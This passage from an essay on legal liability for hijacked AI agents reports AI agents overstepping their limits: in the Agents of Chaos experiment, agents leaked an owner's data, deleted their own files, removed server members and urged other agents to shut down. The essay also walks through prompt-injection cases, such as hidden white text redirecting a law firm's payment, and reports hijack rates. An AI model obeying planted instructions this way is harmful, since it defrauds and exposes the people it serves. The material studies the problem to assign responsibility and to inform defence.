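OpenAI calls the LASST suit "completely without merit". In response to the state, it says the suit singles it out over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. If every laboratory has identified the problem, OpenAI can hardly call it unforeseeable, though it may be able to show that its precautions were no worse than anyone else's. Builders who defend a hijacking case by pointing out that nobody has solved prompt injection will also find it hard to call the hijacking unforeseeable.

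Both suits rely on California's Unfair Competition Law rather than ordinary negligence, and the state adds a claim of public nuisance, which concerns interference with rights that a community shares. LASST wants court orders but no damages, while the state also wants civil penalties, restitution and any profits from the alleged violations. The court could therefore resolve both cases without deciding whether OpenAI owed Hugging Face a duty of care. It also won't have to consider whether a hijacker's crime is a superseding cause, because there was no hijacker. A win for California would make it harder for builders to call their agents' behaviour unforeseeable, but a builder sued over the law firm's $100,000 could still argue that the thief's crime was a superseding cause.

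## The view that the deployer must answer for the powers it gave the agent

The law firm's client chose the firm, not the agent, its vendor or the underlying model. The firm gave the agent access to her money and to an inbox that any stranger can write to, because that cost less than having a person approve each payment. On this view, the firm should answer to her first, regardless of what it later recovers from the companies that built the agent.

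Part of the argument is that a business that keeps the savings from automation should, in fairness, also bear the losses. The argument is also practical, since the client knows who the firm is and can sue it without working out whether the fault lay in the model, the tools or the settings. The firm has the logs and a contract with the vendor, so it is much better placed to argue over where the fault lay. *9 Insidious Ways that AI Agents Increase Your Risk*, a client alert from the US law firm Shumaker, also holds that businesses stay responsible for the tasks they delegate, and it lists indirect prompt injection as the first risk.

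This view concerns civil liability more than blame. A firm that chose a reputable agent and set it up sensibly might still owe the client $100,000, though few people would think worse of the firm for having been robbed.

### More power than the job needs

The most direct way to hold the deployer liable is to show that it was itself careless. US courts often bar negligence claims for purely financial loss, but a lawyer who holds a client's money owes the client duties that a software vendor doesn't, so that rule is unlikely to protect the firm. The dispute would then be about what a careful firm would have done. In a June 2026 article, the US law firm Frankfurt Kurnit suggests that courts may look at how a business chose its vendor, tested the agent, monitored it, kept people involved and responded to incidents.

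Permissions deserve at least as much attention, because they determine how much damage a successful attacker can do. Cline's agent had far wider permissions than it needed to sort problem reports. The law firm's agent needed to make payments, but not to any account. The firm could have limited it to accounts already on file and had an employee add new ones.

*Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (June 2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, divides the work of securing agents between companies. The Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. It asks model developers to anticipate how customers will use their models, assess the general risks and keep working on defences against prompt injection. It suggests that deployers run agents in isolated environments, give them only the access they need, watch for odd behaviour, check inputs and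 outputs, and keep logs that investigators can use. Users decide what to trust an agent with, and the brief points out that the potential damage grows with the permissions they grant.

The brief also describes what some security practitioners call the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate with the outside world. One proposal would prohibit any single agent from having all three, as the law firm's agent did.

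This division of tasks is sensible, but it doesn't allocate liability, and companies that train models have an obvious interest in calling security a "shared responsibility". Narrower permissions also make agents less useful, as the brief accepts, and its advice is for deployers to weigh that trade-off. A deployer with a good reason for granting a risky power would therefore be following the advice. The law firm would struggle to find such a reason, since on the figures assumed earlier it would have had to check only 40 payments a year.

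### Two weeks of attacks on live agents

Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, tested what happens when agents have broad powers and outsiders can talk to them. They set up six agents using OpenClaw, the same software that the Cline intruder installed on programmers' machines. Four ran on the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 and two on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Each had a human owner, an email account, its own virtual machine and access to a chat server. The agents could run commands freely and rewrite their own standing instructions. Twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying to break them.

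One outsider asked an agent called Jarvis for the social security number in its owner's email. Jarvis refused. When the outsider asked for the whole email instead, Jarvis sent it, including the number, bank details and medical information. In another case, an outsider impersonated the owner of an agent called Ash by copying the owner's display name. Ash detected the trick in the channel where the two had already been talking, because the account's permanent ID hadn't changed. But in a new private channel, Ash accepted the name, deleted its memory and instruction files, and let the impostor reassign administrative access.

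The case closest to the law firm's began when a researcher persuaded Ash to help write a "constitution" for the chat server and store a link to it in memory. The researcher could still edit the document, and added "holidays" on which agents had to behave in certain ways, along with a list of banned members. Ash then removed people from the server and tried to get other agents to shut down. It also sent the link to another agent without being asked.

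The agents resisted some attacks. One rejected instructions hidden in an image and in encoded text, as well as more than 14 variations on a fake administrator command.

Shapira and colleagues also ask who was at fault when Ash wiped its own email set-up because an outsider wanted it to delete a secret. Their candidates are the outsider, the agent, the owner who set no access controls, the software developers who gave the agent unrestricted access to commands, and the model developer. They don't pick one. They want builders and deployers, at a minimum, to spell out what human oversight exists and what it can plausibly achieve.

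The experiment shows that these failures can happen but doesn't measure how often, and its agents had more freedom than a careful business would allow. That freedom counts in favour of holding deployers responsible, since Ash could remove people from the server only because somebody had given it that power. The impostor case is harder to judge, because an ordinary owner might not learn that the agent relied on display names until somebody exploited it, though putting the owner's permanent ID in the agent's instructions would have partly fixed the problem.

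### In the deployer's name

Deployers may also have to answer for what an agent says or does on their behalf. The best-known case is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt booked flights after a grandmother's death, relying on advice from the airline's chatbot that customers could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Another page on the site said the policy didn't cover completed trips, and Air Canada refused a refund.

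Air Canada denied that it was liable for what the chatbot said. The tribunal took Air Canada to be arguing that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", an argument it called "a remarkable submission". The chatbot was just part of the airline's website. Air Canada had to pay C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

Frankfurt Kurnit read the case as a sign that companies won't be able to disclaim responsibility for AI tools they choose to deploy. The decision itself is narrower, because Moffatt won on negligent misrepresentation, with the tribunal finding that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The tribunal hardly discussed what reasonable care would have involved, so in practice the liability came close to automatic. But the case involved no attacker, and if an outsider had planted the false policy, Air Canada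 could have argued that its security was reasonable, just as it could if a hacker had altered an ordinary web page. The decision also came from a small-claims tribunal and doesn't bind other courts.

California's AB 316, the law that LASST invoked against OpenAI, has a similar limit. It applies to anyone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system, which includes deployers, so the law firm couldn't blame its agent, though it could still blame the thief.

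US agency law, which covers people who act for others, addresses the problem through the agent's authority. Riedl and Desai explain in *AI Agents and the Law* that an agent's actual authority covers what the principal (the person it acts for) asked for, plus what the agent reasonably understands the task to require. Apparent authority depends on what the principal's own conduct leads an outsider to believe. It can bind a principal who never authorised the act, because the principal is the one who can control appearances.

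The firm authorised the agent to pay its client, not a thief, so the agent had no actual authority for the transfer. But the bank received a valid instruction through a channel the firm had set up, so it can rely on apparent authority. Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, which governs business transfers in US states, generally leads to the same result. If the bank followed an agreed and commercially reasonable security procedure in good faith, the customer usually bears the loss. The firm therefore can't easily pass the $100,000 loss on to its bank. Apparent authority doesn't help the client, though, because she never dealt with the agent or relied on it having authority.

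### Whose work the agent was doing

In England and the United States, an employer is liable for wrongs its employees commit at work (vicarious liability), but not normally for their private ventures. In *WM Morrison Supermarkets v Various Claimants* (2020), an auditor had published the payroll data of nearly 100,000 colleagues. The UK Supreme Court held that the supermarket was not vicariously liable, because he was pursuing a personal vendetta, not his employer's business.

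Although a hijacked agent may resemble that auditor, since nobody at the firm wanted the thief to have the money, an AI agent has no private life in which to pursue ventures of its own. *Agents Aren't Agents*, a position paper on AI and agency law, therefore argues that courts should treat everything an AI agent does as within the scope of its employment and hold its provider fully responsible. The argument mainly concerns companies that offer agents as a service, but it applies equally well to a deployer.

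It works less well for hijackings, because the attacker had a private motive, which determined where the money went. The firm could compare its agent to a stolen car, whose owner doesn't usually have to pay for the thief's accidents. But a stolen car is no longer in its owner's possession, whereas the agent was still working through the firm's inbox, on the firm's instructions and with its credentials, and made the fraudulent payment in the course of that work.

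An employee deceived by a fraudster is a closer match. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* places an act outside the scope of employment when it is part of an independent course of conduct that the employee doesn't intend to serve any purpose of the employer. A bookkeeper who pays a forger while making the day's payments is still trying to serve the firm, so this test doesn't exclude the payment. The agent's payment is similar, because the white text only changed the destination of money that the firm wanted it to send. The comparison is weaker if hidden text makes the agent do something unrelated, such as emailing the client list to a stranger.

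Some US decisions extend an employer's liability even to acts outside the employee's job. In *Ira S. Bushey & Sons v. United States* (1968), a drunken sailor returning to his Coast Guard ship, which was under repair in a dry dock, turned some wheels and let water into the dock. A federal appeals court held the government liable because damage by returning sailors was a characteristic risk of running a ship. By the same reasoning, a deployer would be liable for a hijacking, because it is a characteristic risk of running an agent that reads strangers' email.

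Even so, vicarious liability may help the client less than it seems to. An employer is vicariously liable only if the employee committed a wrong, and a bookkeeper who took reasonable care before paying a clever forger hasn't been negligent. Software can't commit a legal wrong, so a court would first have to decide how to judge its conduct. The court might also find that the "agent" in the legal sense is a company. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal court in California let discrimination claims proceed on the theory that Workday, which supplied AI tools for screening job applicants, was an agent of the employers who used them.

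These puzzles may not matter for people who hold other people's money. In *Dreamvar v Mishcon de Reya* (2018), English solicitors had paid out £1.1 million of their client's money for a London house that an impostor was pretending to sell. The trial judge found they had not been negligent, but they were still liable because they held the money on trust and could release it only for a genuine purchase. English courts can excuse trustees who acted honestly and reasonably, but the Court of Appeal upheld the judge's refusal to do so, partly because the solicitors could bear the loss far better than their client. On this reasoning, an English law firm whose hijacked agent paid out a client's money could have to repay it, however innocent the agent's mistake. US lawyers must also keep client money in trust, though whether a careful lawyer has to replace stolen funds may depend on the state.

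### Duties under European law

EU law gives some deployers duties whether or not anyone sues them. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, the AI Act requires deployers of high-risk systems to follow the instructions for use, put competent people in charge of oversight and monitor the system. If they have reason to think it presents a risk even when used as instructed, they must suspend it and tell the provider and the authorities. They must also report serious incidents and keep the logs under their control for at least six months, which would help prove that a hijacking took place.

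These duties don't apply yet. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), they start on the same dates as Article 15, in December 2027 or August 2028 depending on the type of system. Systems already on the market by then are mostly exempt unless their design later changes significantly. It isn't obvious whether replacing an agent's underlying model with a newer one would count as a significant change.

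A recruitment agent, unlike the law firm's payment agent, is likely to count as high-risk. If an applicant hid text in a CV telling the employer's agent to rank them first, a regulator could ask who was overseeing the agent and whether the employer had kept the logs. Article 26 doesn't itself entitle a rejected rival to compensation, but the rival might use a breach of it as evidence of carelessness in a national court.

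The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already applies and covers far more agents. The deployer will usually be the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data, and must take appropriate security measures. It generally has 72 hours after discovering a breach to tell the regulator, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. The newsletter secureagentics, in *update 46 who is actually accountable*, gives the example of a support agent that emails a customer's medical history to a stranger because of prompt injection, and counts this as a reportable breach.

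Victims can claim compensation too. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a hack that exposed the Bulgarian tax agency's data on millions of people. The court found that a successful hack doesn't by itself prove security was inadequate, but that the controller must prove its security was adequate and can't escape liability merely because a criminal did the damage. Ordinary negligence law, by contrast, would make the victims of a leak prove carelessness, often from logs that only the deployer has.

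### What clicking "approve" shows

Unlike the law firm, the employee who started the agent didn't choose it, set its permissions or keep the savings. Nobody asked the employee to approve the payment either, but many agents do ask for approval, and clicking to approve leaves a record that looks like consent. Frankfurt Kurnit say that explicit commands, settings and permission toggles could all be evidence that a user authorised an agent's act. *Agents Aren't Agents* warns that companies can use approvals to recast a harmful outcome as the user's own decision.

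The meaning of an employee's click depends on what was on the screen. If the screen gave only the client's name and the amount, the employee agreed to pay the client but did not agree to the new account number. If it stated plainly that the account differed from the one on file, an employee who clicked without calling the client was careless. The case is different if the prompt appears forty times a morning, because people stop reading it, and its designers ought to know that. The Frontier Model Forum concedes that approvals that users passively click through may create only an "illusion of oversight".

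Choosing an autonomous mode shows even less, only that the user accepted that the agent would act without asking. That choice can be careless, for instance if someone connects an agent to their life savings and sends it to browse unfamiliar websites. But the user hasn't consented to theft, just as someone who gives a cleaner a key hasn't consented to burglary.

### When a consumer's agent spends the money

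People who use agents at home have fewer duties than businesses. They aren't deployers under the AI Act, because its definition, quoted by the German technology organisation VDE, excludes personal non-professional activity. They can still lose money, for example if someone who earns commission on sales hides instructions in a review page and a shopper's agent follows them and buys a $900 watch from an honest shop.

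Nearly every US state has adopted the 1999 Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), which already provides for "electronic agents". Such a program can form a contract even if no individual knew about or reviewed what it did. The official commentary treats the program as a tool and holds whoever employs a tool generally responsible for the results, so a shopper who uses an agent starts at a disadvantage.

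Under UETA, a person who makes an error when dealing with somebody else's electronic agent can undo the transaction if that agent gave no opportunity to prevent or correct the error. The person must tell the other side promptly, return what they received and not have benefited from it. The rule suits someone who types 100 instead of 10. The owner of a hijacked agent would have to argue that the agent's error counts as their own, and the shop would reply that it displayed a confirmation page, which the agent clicked through. The owner could then turn to the ordinary law of mistake, which offers little help when the seller did nothing wrong. Frankfurt Kurnit considers the consumer's position unsettled and expects it to depend on how much authority the consumer delegated and what confirmations the agent's workflow included.

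Riedl and Desai are less worried, because the financial institution behind a purchase can often reverse it if the buyer thinks the agent exceeded its authority. They are probably right about many card purchases. But this would not have helped in the Grok theft, because there is no bank to reverse a cryptocurrency transfer. For bank transfers, the consumer's legal rights are uncertain.

In the United States, Regulation E limits what consumers lose through "unauthorized" electronic transfers, often to $50 if they report the loss quickly. A transfer is unauthorized if a person other than the consumer initiated it without actual authority and the consumer got no benefit from it. An AI agent isn't a person, so a court could hold that the thief initiated the transfer through the agent, which would protect the consumer, or that the consumer initiated it with their own tool, which would not. Consumers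 who give someone else access to their account are also fully liable if that person exceeds the authority they were given, until the consumer tells the bank that the person may no longer make transfers. A bank could argue that this rule covers an agent vendor that holds the consumer's login details.

British consumers have some protection whether or not a payment counts as authorised. Banks must normally refund payments that the customer did not authorise. Since October 2024 they must also reimburse most consumers whom a fraudster tricks into authorising a domestic bank transfer, up to £85,000, unless the customer was grossly negligent. It would be odd if a bank could avoid reimbursing a customer by arguing that the fraudster tricked only the agent, because a customer who never saw the trick had less chance of resisting it than one who was tricked directly.

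### Deployers who cannot repair the model

A small law firm or a person using an agent at home can't inspect a model's training or repair its weaknesses. It can seem unfair to make them answer for a flaw that the best-funded laboratories haven't fixed.

But a deployer doesn't have to understand a model to limit what it can do. A partner who knows nothing about AI can decide that nobody, human or software, pays a new account until someone has phoned the client. The Frontier Model Forum similarly describes the model's failures as hard to predict, but the tools and environment around it as well suited to conventional controls. The deployer can only set such limits, however, if the vendor offers the control. If the product can only be turned on or off, the firm's only precaution is not to use it, and the vendor bears most of the fault for the missing setting.

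The objection is also weaker against the client than against the vendor. *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) treats liability for voluntary reliance on an AI agent separately from the liability of developers and deployers to outsiders. Of the two, only the firm relied on the agent voluntarily. The client could see even less of the model than the firm could, and she had no say over the agent's permissions.

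For small deployers, the greater unfairness may come when they try to recover the money. Frankfurt Kurnit expects vendors to disclaim liability, cap damages and require customers to keep a "human-in-the-loop". Unlike large companies, small ones usually can't negotiate these terms. A vendor could advertise an agent that pays bills without supervision and then, after a theft, point to a clause that required supervision. The clause wouldn't bind the client, so she could still collect from the firm. The firm would then bear a loss that a better product might have prevented, unless insurance covered it or a court refused to enforce the clause.

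## Whether the companies behind the agent can share its excuse

If a court accepts that the law firm's agent was like a defrauded clerk, and that nobody could fairly blame it for paying the thief, the agent vendor and the firm would both like to use that finding. They could argue that because the agent was innocent, the thief is the only wrongdoer and the case against them should end.

Whether a company behind the agent can share its excuse depends on why the agent counts as innocent, and on whether the case against the company rests on the agent's conduct or the company's own.

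### Innocence that others can share

Criminal lawyers distinguish a justification from an excuse. Someone who breaks down a neighbour's door to save a child from a fire has a justification. Breaking the door was right, so the passer-by who lent the axe did nothing wrong either. An excuse applies only to the person who has it, because the act itself was still wrong. The taxi driver in *Contento-Pachon* smuggled cocaine and asked the court not to blame him because traffickers had threatened his family, but those threats would not excuse whoever packed the cocaine into balloons.

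The defrauded clerk needs no justification or excuse, because the clerk committed no theft and, if reasonably careful, wasn't negligent. That helps the employer against any claim that depends on the clerk having done wrong, such as vicarious liability. It doesn't help if the employer itself was careless, for instance by letting one clerk send any sum to any account based on an email.

The agent's innocence can make the company look worse. A toddler's innocence doesn't excuse an adult who left the child with a loaded gun, because that innocence is why the adult had to be careful. Similarly, a vendor that knows a model can't reliably tell instructions from the text of a document has more reason to check the model's payment requests before they reach the bank.

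A company can still use the agent's lack of fault as evidence. If the white text in the PDF would have fooled every competent model on the market, the vendor's choice of model was probably reasonable. But that is irrelevant to whether the vendor should have designed the agent to pause when account details change.

### Drink, insulin and bad company

A party can be guilty despite an innocent act because of prior fault, which is blame for culpably causing the condition that would otherwise be an excuse. Loughnan and Gless (2016), in *Understanding the Law on Intoxicated Offending*, trace its role in the leading English case on voluntary intoxication, *DPP v Majewski* (1977). Majewski got into a bar brawl after taking alcohol, amphetamines and barbiturates, and said he had "completely blanked out". The House of Lords unanimously upheld his assault convictions, in effect blaming him for getting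 into that state.

The rule covers only crimes of "basic intent", such as assault, for which recklessness is generally enough. For crimes of "specific intent", such as theft, a drunk defendant can still argue that he never formed the required intention.

Even within that limit, the reasoning is shaky. Goldberg, Child and colleagues (2021), in *Prior-fault blame in England and Wales, Germany and the Netherlands*, object that getting drunk with a vague sense that something might go wrong is not the same as consciously risking a particular harm. The judges in *Majewski* more or less conceded the point, calling the law "founded on common sense and experience rather than strict logic". Some courts have done without such a rule. In 1997 an Australian court acquitted Nadruku, a rugby league player who had assaulted two women in a Canberra bar, because he had been too drunk to form the necessary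 intent.

*R v Quick* (1973) applies similar thinking to automatism. Quick, a diabetic nurse, was charged with assaulting a patient after he had taken insulin, eaten very little and drunk alcohol. The trial judge ruled that his defence amounted to insanity, so he pleaded guilty and appealed. The Court of Appeal allowed the appeal, holding that the insulin was an external cause and that the jury should have considered automatism. Lord Justice Lawton added that an incapacity won't excuse a defendant who could reasonably have foreseen it, and gave skipping meals while on insulin as an example. But no jury decided whether Quick was at fault.

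In *R v Bailey* (1983), another insulin case, the court was more lenient towards diabetics. According to Oxford University Press's *Chapter 14 Interactive key cases*, defendants lose the defence to a basic-intent crime if they realise they may become aggressive and uncontrollable and deliberately run that risk. The court pointed out that the danger of not eating after taking insulin was not common knowledge, even among diabetics.

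The English courts are stricter about duress. The defendant in *R v Hasan* had worked as a driver and minder for a woman who ran an escort agency. He admitted forcing his way into a house with a knife to steal from a safe, but said that her boyfriend, a drug dealer with a reputation for violence, had threatened his family. The Court of Appeal quashed his conviction, but the House of Lords restored it. Under *Hasan*, people who voluntarily associate with criminals lose the defence if they know, or "ought reasonably to know", that those criminals might use threats to compel them, even if they didn't foresee what crime they would be told to commit. The Court of Appeal later explained in *R v Ali* (2008) that the test is whether there was a foreseeable risk of violent threats, whatever business the person making them is in.

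The diabetic loses the excuse only if he saw the risk, while the gangster's associate loses it even if he was only careless. One reason for the difference may be that diabetics need insulin and nobody needs to work with a violent drug dealer. A company that builds agents falls somewhere in between. Payment agents are useful, so selling them is more like taking insulin than joining a gang. But prompt injection is a well-known danger among companies that build agents, so they resemble a diabetic whose doctor has warned him to eat after taking insulin. A small firm or a home user may not know the danger, and so may be closer to Bailey.

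### The earlier free choice

Lawyers in continental Europe call tracing blame back in this way *actio libera in causa*, meaning an act that was free in its cause. Swiss law, as Loughnan and Gless describe it, holds people liable for crimes they commit while drunk if they got drunk voluntarily, knowing they might then commit a crime, even though the crime itself may not have been a free act.

Germany also punishes the earlier choice as a separate offence. Under section 323a of the German Criminal Code, people who intentionally or negligently get drunk can go to prison for up to five years if they then commit an unlawful act but can't be punished for it because they were drunk. The sentence can't exceed the maximum for that act.

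In an early draft, *Actio libera in causa and Intoxication*, Dimock (2021) arranges such cases by how much the person was at fault in the earlier choice. In one of her examples, a woman asks a hypnotist to implant a suggestion that will compel her to poison her husband a week later. In another, a man with epilepsy forgets his medication and drives. The woman planned the harm, while the man was at most careless, and Dimock thinks that what people should answer for depends on this difference. She would let people keep their defence if they neither intended nor foresaw anything like the result.

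### The agent made no earlier choice

In all of these cases, the same person made the earlier choice and later did the harm. Majewski, for example, both took the drugs and threw the punches. The law firm's agent never chose to become gullible, and it didn't choose its training, tools or inbox. The vendor did make earlier choices, but it didn't send the payment and can't plead that it lost self-control. The doctrine of prior fault removes an excuse from someone who doesn't deserve it, so it doesn't seem to apply to an agent that deserves its excuse or a vendor that never had one.

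This is correct, but the vendor can still be responsible for its own carelessness. A delivery manager might order a diabetic driver to skip lunch and finish the route, knowing the driver takes insulin. If the driver then blacks out and hits a cyclist, automatism may well protect the driver, but the cyclist can still sue the manager's company. That claim doesn't require transferring the driver's guilt to the manager, because the manager was already careless in giving the order. By the same reasoning, a vendor that left out a cheap and obvious safeguard was careless when it shipped the product, even if no thief ever turned up.

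The vendor can still argue that it should answer only for what it did. Leaving out a pause is not stealing, even if the same $100,000 is lost. Goldberg and colleagues complain that the English intoxication rules mislabel people by attributing to them a state of mind they lacked, and calling a careless vendor a thief would be a worse example of the same mistake. The German offence is more accurate because it describes the wrong the person committed.

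Dimock's ranking is still useful as a guide to how serious the company's own wrong was, even though the doctrine doesn't strictly apply.

| What the vendor did before the hijacking | Closest human case | What it could answer for if the client loses money |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberately left a gap for an accomplice to use | Arranging one's own hypnosis in order to kill | Theft, along with the accomplice |
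| Knew of a working attack and sold the agent unchanged | Drinking despite knowing that drink makes one violent | Negligence, or a crime for which recklessness is enough |
| Never thought to test for hidden text | Forgetting epilepsy medication and driving | Negligence |
| Took every worthwhile precaution | Following the doctor's advice and blacking out anyway | Nothing that depends on fault |

(The usual limits on suing for purely financial loss still apply to the negligence claims.)

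### Whose intent the payment carries

The agent's payment looks purposeful, so a court may want to know whose purpose it was. Gervais and Nay answer by examining how different areas of law use intent. Contract law uses it to separate binding promises from other talk. In *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), Virginia's highest court enforced the sale of a farm even though the seller said he had been joking, because his words and conduct had reasonably conveyed a serious offer. Criminal law uses intent to grade blame. Tort law uses it to identify especially risky conduct, and people can count as intending a harm that they knew was substantially certain to follow.

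Applying this to the law firm gives three answers for a single payment. To the bank, the payment was the firm's intended act, because it looked like one and came through the firm's own channel. For the crime of theft, only the attacker's intent matters. A tort claim against the vendor would depend on what the vendor knew when it sold the agent.

That last point could count against vendors. On the figures assumed earlier, a vendor with 1,000 customers and no pause should expect about ten thefts a year, so someone is practically certain to lose money. But the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts* advises courts to reserve this kind of intent for harm to a particular victim or a small group, because otherwise every large manufacturer would be treated as intending the accidents it can predict from statistics.

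Gervais and Nay offer five factors for deciding when to treat an AI system's conduct as intentional: how far it acts on its own initiative, how persistently it pursues a goal, whether its design induces people to rely on it, how opaque it is, and how risky the setting is. A hijacked agent could score highly on all five, but the factors don't help decide whose intention it was carrying out. The framework attributes an agent's conduct to its human principals, and the thief was never one of them, even though the injected instructions looked like a principal's.

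A court could fill this gap by asking whose purpose explains the part of the act that did the harm. The firm's purpose explains why the agent paid $100,000 that day, but only the thief's purpose explains why the money went to that account. Under this test, the thief intended to steal and the firm intended to pay its client.

Attribution also weakens the argument that the agent made no earlier choice. If the law treats the agent's payment as the firm's own act, then the firm both chose the settings and made the payment, just as Majewski both took the drugs and threw the punches. If the firm says a thief deceived it, the client can reply that the firm had made itself easy to deceive, which is a good answer to a claim of reasonable care. That reply would not make the firm guilty of theft, because even the English rules on drunkenness don't supply the intention that theft requires.

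### What a prosecutor would have to prove

In the law firm's case, a careless company has probably not committed any obvious crime. In England, theft requires dishonesty and an intention to deprive the owner, and the Model Penal Code requires a similar purpose, so recklessness about whether somebody else will steal is not enough.

The legal position changes if someone dies. Suppose hidden text in a referral letter makes a hospital's agent change a patient's dose, and the new dose is fatal. Recklessly causing a death is manslaughter under the Model Penal Code. In the United Kingdom, an organisation can commit corporate manslaughter if a gross failure in the way it manages its activities causes a death and its senior managers played a substantial part in that failure.

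Gervais and Nay would have prosecutors look at the decision to deploy the agent. Under the Code, recklessness means consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk, so a company could be reckless in releasing an agent into a dangerous setting without proper safeguards even if nobody foresaw the exact harm. They support this with an experiment in which an AI agent had to build a working server while its software environment kept failing, with missing components, blocked permissions and corrupted files. In 50 trials, the agent often changed its methods and sometimes gave up, but it never switched to a different goal. They conclude that companies deploying such agents can't easily call what the agents do a freak accident.

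The experiment is weak evidence about hijacking because it tested whether obstacles would make an agent abandon its goal, whereas a hijacker gives the agent a new one. Persistence could make a hijacking more harmful, since an agent that works around a blocked permission for its user might do the same for a hijacker. But to show that a company knew its agent was easy to hijack, a prosecutor would need evidence closer to OpenAI's resignation-letter test or the report that Cline received before its intrusion.

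A company can't necessarily protect itself by avoiding knowledge of its agent's weaknesses. US courts can treat "willful blindness" as knowledge, and Gervais and Nay argue that refusing to run available tests on an agent in a high-risk setting could support that inference. But the Code requires awareness of a high probability that the fact exists. A hospital might meet that standard if its engineers had twice watched the agent obey a planted letter and its managers then cancelled the testing, but merely having read about prompt injection would not be enough.

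Companies add a further difficulty because one team may know about the flaw while another, which doesn't, connects the agent to patients' prescriptions. Some US courts have added together what different employees knew and attributed the total to the company. Hörnle's *The Challenges of Human–Robot Interaction for Substantive Criminal Law* describes a more cautious proposal by Thomas Weigend, who would make companies criminally liable for what their robots do only if people acting for the company were at least negligent in designing, programming or controlling the robots.

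Hörnle is wary of going further than that. She accepts that exposing people to a somewhat unpredictable machine might reasonably be called negligent at first, but doubts that this would be a good rule in the long run. She would rather have strict licensing and compensation without proof of fault, and would not punish people merely for developing and selling machines that learn. That seems right for prompt injection too, because if nobody can remove the weakness entirely, making it a crime to sell an imperfect agent would ban agents altogether.

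A narrower option is to punish dangerous deployment directly, as Germany punishes dangerous drunkenness. Gervais and Nay suggest "endangerment" offences for people who knowingly expose others to a substantial and unjustifiable risk, whether or not harm follows. The Model Penal Code already has a general endangerment offence, but it covers only the danger of death or serious injury, so a legislature would have to write a new one for agents that handle money. Gervais and Nay themselves want criminal law to remain a backstop.

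### California's ban on blaming the AI

California has barred one version of the shared excuse in civil cases. AB 316 took effect on 1 January 2026 as section 1714.46 of the state's Civil Code. Under it, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed the claimant may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff".

The definition of AI in Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1714.46* covers any machine-based system, whatever its level of autonomy, that infers from its input how to produce outputs that can influence physical or virtual environments. Both a bare language model and a finished payment agent qualify, so the law binds the model developer, the agent vendor, the firm and probably even the employee. A thief who steers somebody else's agent has arguably "used" it as well. But according to *Governor signs bill that will help ensure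 accountability for AI harm* (2025), from the Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, the ban applies to civil defendants, so it doesn't affect prosecutions.

AB 316 removes a defence without creating a new claim, so the client would still have to show that somebody owed her a duty and broke it. The bill analysis by the California Legislature (2025) cites the state's existing rule that people are responsible for injuries they cause through lack of ordinary care. It also notes late amendments clarifying that defendants can still raise any other affirmative defence, including evidence on causation and foreseeability, and present evidence of the fault of "any other person or entity". In *Acting with AI*, Yao (2026) concludes that the law rejects autonomy as a complete excuse but leaves open how to divide responsibility among the user, the developer and the system's design.

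A company whose agent was hijacked still has most of its best arguments. The vendor can say that the thief's crime was the real cause of the loss, that the firm gave the agent too much power, or that nobody could have foreseen this kind of attack, though that last argument is weak given what builders have published. The firm can say that the vendor sold it an agent with no built-in pause. Neither can ask the court to assign a share of the fault to the agent, because it is software and so presumably not a "person or entity".

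The vendor might argue that it told the agent never to take orders from documents and that the agent disobeyed. This argument is harder to classify. If the vendor means that the agent, not the vendor, is responsible for the disobedience, AB 316 probably bars the argument. If the vendor offers the instruction as evidence that it took care, a court should probably consider it, though one written rule is weak evidence of care when builders know that models sometimes break such rules.

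The ban will therefore affect few cases in which everyone agrees there was an attack, because a thief is much easier to blame than a machine. It matters more when the company can't prove an attack. If the law firm had deleted the PDF and kept no logs, it would have no evidence of a thief's instructions, only a payment to the wrong account. The firm's most natural defence might then be that the agent acted by itself, but California bars that defence.

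## Whether hijacking can be prevented, and who is best placed to do it

A company that can't blame its agent may still argue that it could not have prevented the attack. If true, this is a good defense against both blame and a negligence claim. People don't deserve blame for failing to do the impossible, and the duty of care in England and the United States requires only precautions that a reasonable person could take.

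Another approach to liability is economic and doesn't depend on blame. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the law professor Guido Calabresi argued that the law should generally place a loss on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply, a party lawyers call the least-cost avoider. If that party has to pay for accidents, it will take any precaution that costs less than the losses it prevents. This is an argument about what liability rules should achieve, and courts don't apply it as a rule in itself. But like the duty of care, it depends on which defences work and who can install them.

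### What recent tests found

In 2024 researchers built AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark for attacks on agents. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) describes another early test, in which attackers hijacked an agent built on GPT-4 in about one case in four. Those results are now out of date because models have improved a great deal. A fixed list of attacks also can't show what happens once attackers have studied a defence.

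In September 2026 Anthropic published a system card (a report on a model's tests) for Claude Fable 5.1, since followed by Fable 5.2. One test used 1,804 attacks across 37 scenarios, including data leaks and unintended payments. The security company Gray Swan had picked the attacks from public hacking contests because they worked on several models. About one attempt in a thousand hijacked Fable 5.1, and an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 1 per cent of the time. Among other companies' models, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash did best, at 9.2 per cent after 15 attempts. Most were hijacked between 24 and 53 per cent of the time.

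In a much harsher test, Gray Swan trained an automated attacker on 40 coding scenarios and then let it make 200 attempts at each of the same 40. It hijacked the agent in 57 per cent of attempts, and at least once in 38 scenarios. When Anthropic switched on a filter that inspects incoming text, the attacker still succeeded in 13 per cent of attempts, and at least once in 36 scenarios.

Anthropic calls this a highly permissive test, because real attackers rarely know their target's set-up and risk detection with every attempt. That is a fair point about the law firm, whose set-up a thief would have to guess, but it is less reassuring for a popular product that an attacker can buy and practise on at home.

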